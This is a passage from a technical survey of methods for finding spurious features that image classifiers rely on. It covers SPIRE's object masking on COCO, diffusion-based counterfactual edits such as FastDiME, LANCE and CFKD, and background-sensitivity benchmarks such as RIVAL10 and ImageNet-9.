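| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% | −0.01 |
| Bird | Sheep | 1% | 1% | 0.00 |
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% | 0.83 |
| Dog | Sheep | 1% | 3% | 1.05 |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% | 5.44 |
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% | 6.56 |

The bias values are hard to compare between rows because the maximum depends on how common the second object is. For people, the maximum is (1 − 0.54) / 0.54, or 0.85, and the value for tennis rackets is close to it.

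Ties and cats form a negative pattern. Cats are rarer in pictures with a tie than elsewhere, and the classifier seems to use a cat as evidence against a tie, so hiding the cat can change the prediction from "no tie" to "tie". According to Plumb and colleagues, earlier methods had found only positive patterns. They also expect SPIRE to miss many negative patterns, because objects that seldom appear together leave few pictures in Both.

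Individual rates are also uncertain when a pair has few pictures. If a pair has 25 pictures and the prediction changes in 10 of them, the true rate could be between about 20% and 60%. A pair with a true rate of 20% would reach the threshold about 2% of the time, so a few of the 29 may be on the list partly by chance.

### Correlation is a poor guide to reliance

The toothbrush and bird pairs both passed the 40% threshold with essentially no correlation in the data, which suggests that a developer can't replace the edits by counting how often objects appear together. One possible reason is that the bias depends only on whether a person is somewhere in the picture, while a classifier might learn something more specific, such as a hand near a mouth. The edit may also have changed the predictions, because a person brushing their teeth can fill most of the frame, and the grey rectangle then hides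 nearly everything except the toothbrush.

There is better evidence for the opposite case, in which a correlation exists but the classifier doesn't rely on it. Plumb and colleagues found 13 pairs with at least 100 test pictures in every split. For each pair, they built training sets of 2,000 pictures, half of them with the main object and half with the second object. Across these sets, they varied the share of pictures with the second object that also contained the main one, from 2.5% to 97.5%. They then measured accuracy with equal weight on the four splits. In eight pairs, accuracy fell as the correlation became stronger in either direction. In the other five, it barely fell as the positive correlation approached its maximum, so these classifiers apparently didn't rely on the second object even when it strongly predicted the main one in training.

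The same experiment tests the prediction-change rate, since the researchers controlled the correlation. The rate generally changed more with the correlation in the eight pairs where accuracy had fallen than in the other five.

### What a grey rectangle does to a picture

In SPIRE, a prediction may change because of the grey rectangle rather than because the object is gone. Classifiers aren't trained on pictures with such rectangles and may react to them unpredictably. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50's predictions soon changed, even when they started with the least relevant patches. With half the picture blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". A single grey rectangle looks less like a crossword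 than scattered squares do, but the researchers reached similar conclusions with other fills and shapes.

Vision transformers are networks that process a picture as a list of patches, so part of a picture can be removed more cleanly by deleting its patches from the list than by painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the predictions mostly stayed the same. The method only works for transformers and requires access to the network's internals.

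Plumb and colleagues argue that grey rectangles don't explain their results, because the prediction changed only 10.0% of the time on average across all the pairs they tested, with a median of 7.7%. If grey rectangles usually flipped predictions, these figures would be much higher. The argument is weaker for people, who often take up a large part of the picture, than for small objects. A stricter control would cover an area of the same size, in the same picture, that doesn't contain a person.

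The choice of edit affects how often predictions change. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to tell runways from streets, using pictures whose captions contained one of these words. Hiding airplanes behind grey rectangles changed the prediction 52.6% of the time. With in-painting, in which a second network fills in the object's outline with invented background, the rate was 42.6%. Either the grey itself changes some predictions or the in-painting leaves traces of the airplane, but these two rates aren't enough to tell which. In-painting is also less suited to large objects, because the network has to invent most of the scene, so Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture.

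A rectangle also hides whatever else is inside it, such as part of the net or the tennis court. Cutting along the object's outline reduces this problem, but a network doesn't process an object separately from its surroundings. Meivar and Avidan (2026) show this with the reverse edit in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*. They kept one object visible and painted the rest of the picture grey. They then used a network's internal description of the object, taken only from the object's location, to search a database for objects of the same kind. The ten networks they tested kept 28% to 67% of their accuracy. On average, they kept 80% for large objects and 20% for small ones. When a search failed, the description typically resembled those of objects on plain backgrounds, so the networks had encoded the grey as background.

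This matters for a small object such as a tennis racket, because part of the 63% may reflect sensitivity to any large change nearby. When Meivar and Avidan also tried blurred or shuffled pixels in place of the grey, the share of accuracy the networks kept changed by about five points, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. SPIRE's ranking of object pairs may likewise be more trustworthy than its individual rates, although Meivar and Avidan ranked networks rather than object pairs.

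### Checking the patterns on real photographs

The best evidence for the 29 patterns comes from unedited photographs, which contain no editing artefacts. Plumb and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy differed substantially between photographs with and without the second object, generally in the direction expected from the bias. For runways, accuracy was 89.3% with airplanes and 50.7% without.

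One could search for patterns this way from the start. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) divides the classifier's average confidence in an object when a companion is present by its average confidence when the companion is absent, and looks for the companion with the highest ratio. This needs no masks, only a list of the objects in each picture. But it depends on rare photographs. The paper's dataset had 2,209 pictures of skis with a person and 29 without. The photographs may also differ in other ways, as with the cows on sand. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without people appear from more varied angles. For the tennis racket, the edits and the photographs give the same result despite their different weaknesses.

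Retraining gives some further support. SPIRE's repair step adds and removes objects in copies of the training pictures so that the two objects become statistically independent, then retrains the last layer on the originals and the copies. This shrank the hallucination gap for all 29 patterns, by 28% on average, and the recall gap for 24 of them, with an average reduction of 14%. For tennis rackets, accuracy without people rose from 44.5% to 48.1% and accuracy with people fell from 85.5% to 81.9%, so the gap narrowed as expected but most of it remained. (These figures use a different decision threshold from the table above.)

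ResNet-18 is an old, small network, but newer ones also seem to have the problem. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models from five modern families recognise COCO objects in usual and unusual combinations with other objects. The models did 5.4 to 11.0 points worse on the unusual combinations, and more training data did not reliably help.

### What the object list leaves out

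SPIRE can only find a feature that somebody has outlined. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) labelled things with clear boundaries and left out "stuff" such as sky, street and grass. They also considered but dropped some categories, including hats, shoes, windows, street signs and plates. With these labels, SPIRE can't test whether the classifier recognises rackets by the tennis court, even though the saliency map highlighted the court. SPIRE would also miss a copyright tag like the one on the horse photographs unless somebody had added "tag" to the list of categories. It can't find colours, lighting or the hospital signature in an X-ray, because they aren't objects.

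Testing one companion object at a time can also miss a classifier's reliance on several. If either a person or a ball is enough for the classifier to predict a racket, hiding just one of them may not change the prediction. Plumb and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

More than half of the possible pairs had too few pictures in Both to test. Some, such as toasters and giraffes, never appear together in COCO's training pictures, and such unfamiliar pairings can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Using computer-generated scenes, Gairola and colleagues found that a modern classifier recognised 98% of objects on their own and 67% of objects placed among other objects it had never seen them with, while people recognised 98% and 97%.

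### The cost of the outlines

Almost all the human labour goes into annotating the images before SPIRE starts. To build COCO, Lin and colleagues had eight crowd workers per picture list the categories of object in it, which took about 20,000 hours. Marking the position of every object took another 10,000. Drawing the outlines took over 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 55,000 hours for 2.5 million objects, and three to five other workers then checked each outline. Lin and colleagues put the total at over 70,000 hours.

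A COCO classifier usually trains on a smaller part of the dataset. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports 849,949 objects in 118,287 pictures, and says that listing, locating and outlining each object takes 122.4 seconds on average. This comes to about 28,900 hours, or some 15 years of full-time work for one person, before any checking.

After that, SPIRE needs very little human labour. Someone has to judge whether each of 29 patterns is spurious, which would take less than two and a half hours even at five minutes each. Most of these judgements are easy; for example, a person is plainly not part of a tennis racket. Airplanes on runways are harder to judge because the answer depends on the task. Plumb and colleagues called this pattern spurious, reasoning that a classifier could well encounter more empty runways in use. Checking the patterns on real photographs also requires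 finding pictures for the smallest splits.

Whether 28,900 hours is the right estimate of the labour depends on the user. Anyone who studies a COCO classifier has no masks to draw, because COCO's masks are free and work for any number of models. A hospital with its own X-rays would have to start from scratch, probably with radiologists instead of crowd workers. But most of the labour is needed only to search without a particular suspicion, so a hospital that already had one would need far fewer masks. Outlining one object in each of 100 pictures takes a little over two hours at COCO's rate of 79 seconds per outline.

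Full outlines may also be unnecessary for SPIRE. Its grey rectangles follow an object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it, which *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* estimates a person can draw in seven seconds. Boxes would have reduced the 28,900 hours to about 11,900. However, SPIRE must leave the main object uncovered, and with only a box around the racket, part of the player's arm would stay visible too.

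### Two variants that need fewer masks

In a 2022 version of the paper, Plumb and colleagues added two variants for datasets without object masks. They tested how well both variants repair classifiers, so it remains unclear how well either would find unknown patterns.

SPIRE-R doesn't edit the picture. It edits the activations in the penultimate layer, which it treats as a list of numbers $r$. The software first trains a simple linear model to predict from $r$ whether the picture contains the second object. This model has a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$. To "remove" the object, the software repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of $w$,

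$$r \leftarrow r - 0.1\,w$$

until the linear model's estimated probability that the object is present falls to 0.0001. To "add" the object, it moves the other way.

Because a class score is a weighted sum of these activations, each step changes the score for "tennis racket" by $-0.1\,(w_{\text{racket}} \cdot w)$, where $w_{\text{racket}}$ holds the classifier's weights for that class. If $w_{\text{racket}}$ and $w$ point in similar directions, removing "person" lowers the racket score. However, the linear model learns anything that helps it predict a person, which may include the tennis court. If it does, a changed prediction after this edit is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on people than a changed prediction after hiding them. The edit may also miss some information about people, since it removes only the most obvious signal.

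SPIRE-R still needs someone to name the second object and record whether it is present in each picture, which is much quicker than outlining the object. Unlike ordinary SPIRE, it also needs access to the penultimate layer.

The other variant, SPIRE-EM, gets its masks from an external model. Plumb and colleagues used it on photographs of skin lesions, some of which show stickers. Software cut each photograph into segments, calculated each segment's average colour, and grouped the colours into nine clusters. A person looked at a few pictures from each cluster and decided whether it represented stickers. The software then assigned every remaining segment to its nearest cluster, which produced a sticker mask for each photograph.

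The masks covered 86.7% of the sticker area, and 99.0% of the area they marked was sticker. Nine judgements therefore replaced thousands of outlines, although part of a sticker will often remain visible after removal. The procedure works because the stickers differ in colour from skin, and it would not separate a person from a tennis court. It also requires somebody to suspect the stickers first. A pretrained segmentation model could outline many more kinds of object.

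## Counterfactual images made by generative models

SPIRE can hide an object only after somebody has outlined it, and it leaves a grey rectangle behind. A generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures, can avoid both problems. It can turn a chest X-ray with a pacemaker into what looks like the same chest without one, even if nobody has marked the pacemaker's pixels. It can also alter properties that cannot be outlined, such as the brightness of a whole photograph or the size of a cell.

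One common design is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. Because the decoder has learned to produce plausible pictures, a small change to the code tends to change something recognisable, such as a smile. Software finds the right change using the classifier's gradient, which shows how each number in the code affects the classifier's score. Diffusion models instead add noise to a picture and then remove it in many small steps, each guided by the gradient.

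The choice of classifier that supplies the gradient affects what the edit can reveal. If it is the classifier under audit, the edit is meant to flip that classifier's label, and a person looks at what changed, so nobody needs to suspect a particular feature beforehand. If it is a separate classifier for a suspected feature, such as pacemakers, the edit changes that feature and should leave the rest of the image unchanged. The auditor then measures how the audited classifier's output changes.

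Label-flipping edits can expose features that a saliency map can't show. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, studied a model that sorts ovarian follicles by their stage of growth, which depends on layers of cells inside the follicle. Its heatmaps didn't match this rule, but they didn't reveal what the model used instead. Label-flipping edits made the follicles larger or smaller, which pointed to size. (The edits came from a new classifier trained on the same follicles, so they don't strictly explain the original model.)

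### FastDiME: taking out the pacemaker

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "shortcut counterfactual" for an edit that changes only the suspected feature. Its method, FastDiME, speeds up DiME, a diffusion method from *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022).

DiME is slow because a classifier gives useful gradients only on clean pictures, while the picture being edited is full of noise. At every step, DiME therefore runs a second denoising process to get a clean version. FastDiME estimates the clean version in one calculation:

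$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\bar{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the model's estimate of the noise in it, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a known number that falls as the noise increases. The computation now grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. For 1,000 photographs of faces, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes. FastDiME took 36 minutes without the mask described next, which is the reported 20-fold speedup, and 46 minutes with it, a speedup of about 16-fold.

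The mask limits how much of the picture changes. Halfway through the process, the software starts comparing the estimated clean picture with the original. It marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, widens the marked areas a little, and restores everything else from the original. It repeats this at each later step, which is why Weng and colleagues call the mask self-optimised. Nobody has to draw the mask, but it covers whatever the edit has changed most, which may include more than the pacemaker.

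To test whether such edits measure reliance, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive pictures had the suspected feature. They then switched the feature on or off in a balanced set of test pictures and calculated the mean absolute difference in the classifier's confidence:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f(x_i) - f(x_i^c)\right|$$

where $x_i^c$ is the edited copy of picture $x_i$. Unlike the prediction-change rate, this also counts changes too small to alter the label.

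| Task | Suspected feature | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The measure rises with the correlation in all four datasets. But an auditor usually has only one classifier, and the absolute values are hard to interpret. A score of 0.13 would mean heavy reliance for chest drains and almost none for pacemakers.

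The drain figures are probably too low. The most biased drain classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on X-rays with the same correlation and 0.65 on balanced ones, so it must have relied heavily on drains. Yet removing a drain lowered its confidence by only 0.04 on average, while adding one raised it by 0.22. Many removals may have failed, since in a separate test of edit quality, removing drains changed confidence by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers.

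FastDiME needs images labelled for whether the suspected feature is present, to train the classifier that guides its edits. People labelled the pacemakers and ruler marks by hand with an annotation tool. For the drains, Weng and colleagues trained a network on 3,543 X-rays labelled by radiologists and non-experts, then used its most confident predictions to label more. The auditor can then test the audited classifier on new X-rays without knowing the diagnoses.

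### Showing one classifier's edits to others

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use label-flipping edits but reduce the need for a person to interpret each one. They edit an image to lower the score of one classifier, the base, then run other classifiers on the edited image. If the edit for "pointy nose" also lowers the score for "arched eyebrows", the two classifiers probably share a feature.

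The edit changes the latent code $z_0$ of an autoencoder with decoder $D$:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

The software increases $\lambda$ until the base classifier's output $f_b$, which lies between 0 and 1, has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. It then measures how much the output of another classifier, $f_1$, differs between the unedited and the edited picture, and divides this by the change in the base classifier's output:

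$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}$$

A value of 1 means that both outputs fell by the same amount, 0 means that $f_1$'s output did not change, and −1 means that it rose by as much as the base output fell. The unedited image is the decoder's reconstruction of the original, so details the autoencoder loses don't count as changes.

Cohen and colleagues applied this to public classifiers for 40 facial attributes, with 400 pictures per attribute. "Smiling" was aligned with "mouth slightly open" and "high cheekbones", as expected. "Pointy nose" was aligned with "arched eyebrows", which they consider likely to be spurious. As with SPIRE, correlations in the data did not reliably predict what the classifiers relied on. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the labels but barely aligned, while "pointy nose" and "smiling" were strongly aligned despite a weak correlation.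 Reliance also varied between pictures. The researchers examined two faces closely, and only one showed the link between a pointy nose and a smile.

They also planted a spurious feature by adding 0.3 times the output of the eyebrow classifier to that of the smile classifier. In their example picture, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the edit now visibly altered the eyebrows. This is an easy test, because the same classifier supplied the planted feature and detected it. Eyebrows accounted for only 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall in the combined score, so a relative change isn't a share of the decision.

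Cohen and colleagues tested for biases that classifiers had learned from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water. An ordinary classifier had a relative change of 0.35 with a classifier for water backgrounds, while a classifier trained with Group DRO had 0.25. The Group DRO classifier also did much better on pictures that broke the correlation, with an AUC of 0.92 instead of 0.69. The researchers note that their autoencoder struggled to edit birds, so the relative changes may not reflect all of the classifiers' reliance on the background.

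The method needs the audited classifier's gradients, but not its training data or any masks. It also needs a classifier for every feature it might find. For faces, these classifiers already existed because of a dataset of more than 200,000 pictures with 40 labels each, or over eight million labels. Two classifiers can be aligned because both rely on the same spurious feature. For example, a "cow" classifier and a "chicken" classifier might both react to a beach. The 40 face classifiers differ only in their last layer, so an edit that disturbs their shared layers could change several outputs at once without changing any single visible feature.

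### Letting a language model write the edits

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, use language to decide what to change, so nobody has to list the features or train a classifier for each. For every test picture, LANCE does the following:

1. One model writes a caption, such as "a dog sled pulled by huskies".
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of image (a photograph might become a painting). Software discards edits that come too close to the class name.
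3. A diffusion model edits the picture to match the new caption.
4. The classifier labels both pictures, and the software compares its accuracy and confidence.

The language model writes its edits without access to the classifier's outputs, unlike the agents covered in a later section. Prabhu and colleagues trained it on only 600 example edits written by another language model.

The test of LANCE used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. One control passed the pictures through the diffusion model without an edit, and another changed a random word in the caption. The table gives accuracy in percent for three ordinary classifiers and for CLIP, which matches pictures to text.

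| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

The second row shows that regenerating a picture does almost no harm by itself, but the edits may still have changed the class. Fifteen volunteers rated 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer show the class, a classifier is right to reject their original label, and this alone could explain a large part of a drop of four to eight points.

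The patterns within a class are more useful for finding spurious features. Software groups similar edits and ranks the groups by how much they change the classifier's confidence. ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" depended on the dogs' breed, and its confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the background colour. A person still has to judge these patterns. Each is based on few pictures, since the whole test set had 781 edited pictures, about 52 per class.

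LANCE needs no annotation, but its output was checked by hand. The researchers reviewed 500 caption edits, found that 89% changed what they were supposed to, and looked through all 781 pictures for objectionable content. Volunteers rated the pictures 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well they carried out the edit, where background edits scored lowest at 3.3.

### Asking a teacher whether the label still fits

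In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues introduced in the follicle study, a teacher decides whether each label-flipping edit makes the picture really belong to the new class. This is simpler than working out what changed. Delzer and Bender give the example of a classifier for smiles. If the edit makes the person smile, it is a true counterfactual, but if it only makes a watermark more opaque, it is a false one, and the classifier has probably relied on the watermark.

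The software adds false counterfactuals to the training data with their original label, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process. It also tracks feedback accuracy, the share of edits that the teacher accepts. A low share suggests that the classifier relies on something outside the class, even if nobody has identified it. Poor edits can also lower the share, because a teacher should reject images of noise too.

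The teacher can be a person or an "oracle", a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. In the follicle study, people judged 100 edits in each of three rounds, 300 in total. Afterwards the edits changed the inner cells instead of the size, but there was no unbiased test set to measure the improvement. For a hair-colour classifier, an oracle judged 500 edits per round for up to five rounds, or up to 12 when the correlation was perfect. At five seconds each, the maximum of 6,000 judgements would take a person more than eight hours.

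In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (October 2025), Bender, Delzer and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets, mostly with an oracle as the teacher. Average group accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the artificial Squares pictures and from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles. This suggests that the edits exposed real reliance on spurious features, since retraining on irrelevant edits should achieve little. The teacher's judgements mattered too, because a teacher that answered at random reduced a Squares classifier to chance accuracy. A human teacher improved that classifier, though less than the oracle did. There is little other evidence about human teachers, and anyone who had an oracle could use it in place of the faulty classifier.

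*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that needs far fewer human judgements. It edits pictures along fixed directions in the internal representation of a large pretrained model, such as one direction for hair colour and another for sex. For each direction, a person looks at a collage of before-and-after pairs and makes a single judgement. With five directions, three classifiers and 200 edits per direction for each classifier, this would reduce the number of judgements from 3,000 to five.

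Judging each direction once, rather than every edit, saves labour but can make repair less effective. On Squares, repair with one judgement per direction removed 80.1% of the remaining error, about the same as with an oracle judging every edit (79.2%). On the hair-colour task, it removed 20.9%, compared with 32.7% when the oracle judged every edit, because the directions were less clean and a single verdict accepted or rejected all of a direction's edits together.

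### When an edit changes too much, or nothing visible

All of these methods assume that the prediction changed because of what the edit appears to show. This assumption can fail when the edit produces an adversarial example, a picture with a change that flips the label but may be barely visible. Any edit that follows the audited classifier's gradient could produce one.

The usual safeguard is a generative model that keeps the picture realistic. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough, because a classifier can also behave erratically on realistic pictures, and that DiME and FastDiME have no protection against this. Their alternative, SCE, follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier. In the 2025 tests on Camelyon17, where the hospital's colour cast is the spurious feature, CFKD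 raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with SCE's edits but lowered it to 50.8% with FastDiME's. SCE's protection is incomplete, since on faces it often flipped the label by adding mask-like shapes and textures.

Shortcut counterfactuals are more likely to understate a classifier's reliance on the shortcut than to overstate it. The gradient comes from the pacemaker classifier, so an adversarial edit changes that classifier's output without removing the pacemaker from the image. The audited classifier still receives an image with a pacemaker, so its reliance on the pacemaker looks smaller than it is.

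Edits can also change too much. A generator trained on X-rays where pacemakers accompany enlarged hearts may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. A change in the audited classifier's answer would then be correct. *RadEdit* (2023) raises this concern about medical edits made without masks to limit which regions can change. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by training their pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease and using the self-optimised mask, but some of their edits still changed more than intended.

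Counting how many attributes an edit changes is not enough to judge a counterfactual method. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* points out that a method that exposes every spurious feature will score worse than one that can edit only the core feature, because it changes more attributes.

People can check the edits directly. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) generated 720 pairs of faces from one dataset and 632 from another, with the faces in each pair differing in apparent sex. Annotators assessed whether the edit had changed the sex and preserved other attributes, such as hair colour. This works for visible attributes, but checking whether an edited X-ray still shows the same disease would take a radiologist. Software can do some of the checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*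 (2026) describes a check that locates the target object and requires enough change inside its region and little outside. This check would miss an unwanted change within the region, and it doesn't suit features that fill the whole picture.

Another safeguard is to test classifiers with different training on the same kind of edit. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which the view of the X-ray was correlated with fluid around the lungs. Under the strongest bias, the change rate was 0.593 for an untreated classifier and 0.115 for one trained with added counterfactual images. If flaws in the edits were the main cause of the changes, both classifiers should have reacted strongly. The comparison is imperfect because training on generated images could also teach a classifier to ignore their flaws.

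Bender and colleagues' 2026 method counts a flip only if the audited classifier changes its label on the finished picture and the pretrained model confirms that the intended attribute changed as intended. This removes many false leads. In a test on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, with jets of water as a planted spurious feature, calculations on the internal representation predicted 444 flips for the jets, of which 92 passed both checks. For another direction in that representation, they predicted 309 flips, of which four passed.

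A flip that passes the checks can still be ambiguous, because the checks don't establish that nothing else changed. In a classifier for freight and passenger cars, the method found a previously unreported reliance on railway tracks, with 40 confirmed flips. But many of those edits rebuilt the whole scene, and some left no railway car in it. The classifier labelled such empty tracks "freight car", which would make the tracks a harmful spurious feature, but among the real test photographs with tracks it mislabelled only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars.

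## Measuring reliance on backgrounds with hand-made masks

A generated edit can change more of a picture than intended, as happened with the railway cars. If a person has already marked the object's pixels, software can confine an edit to the object or to the background. Researchers usually alter the object in one copy of each test picture and the background in another, then compare how much accuracy the classifier loses. A classifier that loses more when the background changes depends heavily on the background. SPIRE used COCO's masks to hide one named object at a time, but here the mask only separates the object from the background, so nobody has to name anything in the background.

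### RIVAL10

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called RIVAL10 for such comparisons. It contains about 26,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, regrouped into ten broad classes such as bird, car, ship and truck. Every photograph has a mask of the whole object and labels for 18 attributes, such as wings, wheels and floppy ears. Each attribute present in a photograph also has a mask, but for seven of the 18, including "hairy" and "metallic", this is the mask of the whole object.

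Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first marked which attributes each picture showed, then drew the masks. Of the 218 people who took the entrance test, 90 passed and 39 went on to label attributes. To draw masks, workers had to pass another test by averaging an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7 with the researchers' own masks. IoU is the area that two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The researchers also mixed pictures with known answers into the real tasks, and workers averaged an IoU of 0.745 on these. The masks are therefore decent but inexact, so an edit to the background will sometimes touch the object's edge.

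*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* estimates in its appendix that labelling attributes takes 30 seconds per picture and drawing each mask takes 30 to 45 seconds. An auditor who only wants to compare object and background needs one mask per test picture, which would take 44 to 66 hours for RIVAL10's roughly 5,300 test pictures. Full annotation could take three to four and a half minutes per picture, mostly because pictures have more than four attributes on average.

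### Noise on the object, noise on the background

The main test adds random noise to the object's pixels in one copy of a picture and to all the other pixels in another copy. Moayeri and colleagues did this at seven noise levels, ten times at each. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground) and $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background. The plain difference would be unfair to models that tolerate noise well everywhere, so the researchers divide it by the largest difference possible at the same average accuracy $\bar{a}$. They call the result relative foreground sensitivity:

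$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background does more harm than noise on the object. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy, noise on background | Accuracy, noise on object | Difference | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.33 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 0.50 |
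| C | 50% | 60% | −10 points | −0.11 |

Model A's average accuracy is 0.7, so its RFS is 0.20 / (2 × 0.3), or 0.33. Model B scores higher with half the difference, because at an average of 90% the difference could not exceed 20 points. When the average is close to 0% or 100%, even a small difference can produce a high RFS. A model with accuracies of 100% and 99% gets the maximum RFS of 1, so the two accuracies are worth reading alongside the RFS.

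Moayeri and colleagues also measured accuracy with the whole background greyed out. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) between each object mask and the brightest part of a saliency map from GradCAM, a widely used method.

### Which models leaned on the background

The models are from 2021 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The researchers trained only a new last layer for each network on RIVAL10, after which every model was more than 90% accurate.

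Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below ordinary ResNets. This was unexpected, since earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to adversarial attacks. It also means that detection methods that examine the neurons of an adversarially trained model may find more background features than an ordinary model would use. SimCLR had the next lowest RFS. It is a ResNet trained without labels to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture. CLIP's training on captioned pictures also seemed to lower RFS.

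The RFS of vision transformers rose as the noise increased, while that of ResNets stayed roughly constant. At low noise levels, the transformers' RFS was sometimes below that of ResNets. Transformers also performed well with grey backgrounds, which hurt SimCLR and the adversarially trained ResNets most. When the researchers retrained the last layer on pictures with grey backgrounds, only the transformers kept their accuracy.

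On average, the saliency maps overlapped with the object to a similar degree across models whose RFS differed widely, which is another reason not to rely on the maps alone. Differences between classes were clearer. For ships and birds, noise on the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the object.

### ImageNet-9: the same object on another background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) replaced the background instead of corrupting it. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. In Mixed-Same, each object sits on a background from another picture of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. The "BG-Gap" is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

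A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The BG-Gap, which is the difference between the last two, was therefore 6.0 points. The drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand was 19.9 points, but most of it came from cutting and pasting and from losing the object's own surroundings. The BG-Gap was between 6 and 14 points across the models trained on ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 for models trained only on the nine classes.

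Good evidence that the gap measures reliance comes from a ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on pictures with random backgrounds, which didn't help predict the object's class. It scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of ordinary pictures scored 73.8% and 53.6%. These averages don't show the worst cases, though. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a classifier give the background's class instead of the object's.

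A program called GrabCut made these masks by separating each object from its surroundings, using the bounding boxes ImageNet already had for many pictures. The new human work was checking the test set and removing bad cut-outs.

Researchers still use ImageNet-9 to test newer models. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points for two sizes of DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels. These are about as large as the gap for the ResNet-50 of 2020, although accuracy on Mixed-Rand had risen to 87–90%. The paper's own model, which locates the object and classifies only the patches that cover it, has a gap of 2.4 points.

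*LeVLJEPA*, a July 2026 paper on models trained with pictures and text, has much larger gaps. It reports 91.0% on Mixed-Same and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand for its own model, a gap of 11.3 points, and its figures for two rival training methods imply gaps of 11.1 and 12.1. These numbers don't show that the newer models are worse than DINOv2, because the classifiers on top of them learned from the nine-class pictures, and that kind of training also went with larger gaps in the 2020 results.

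### Hard ImageNet: classes with strong spurious features

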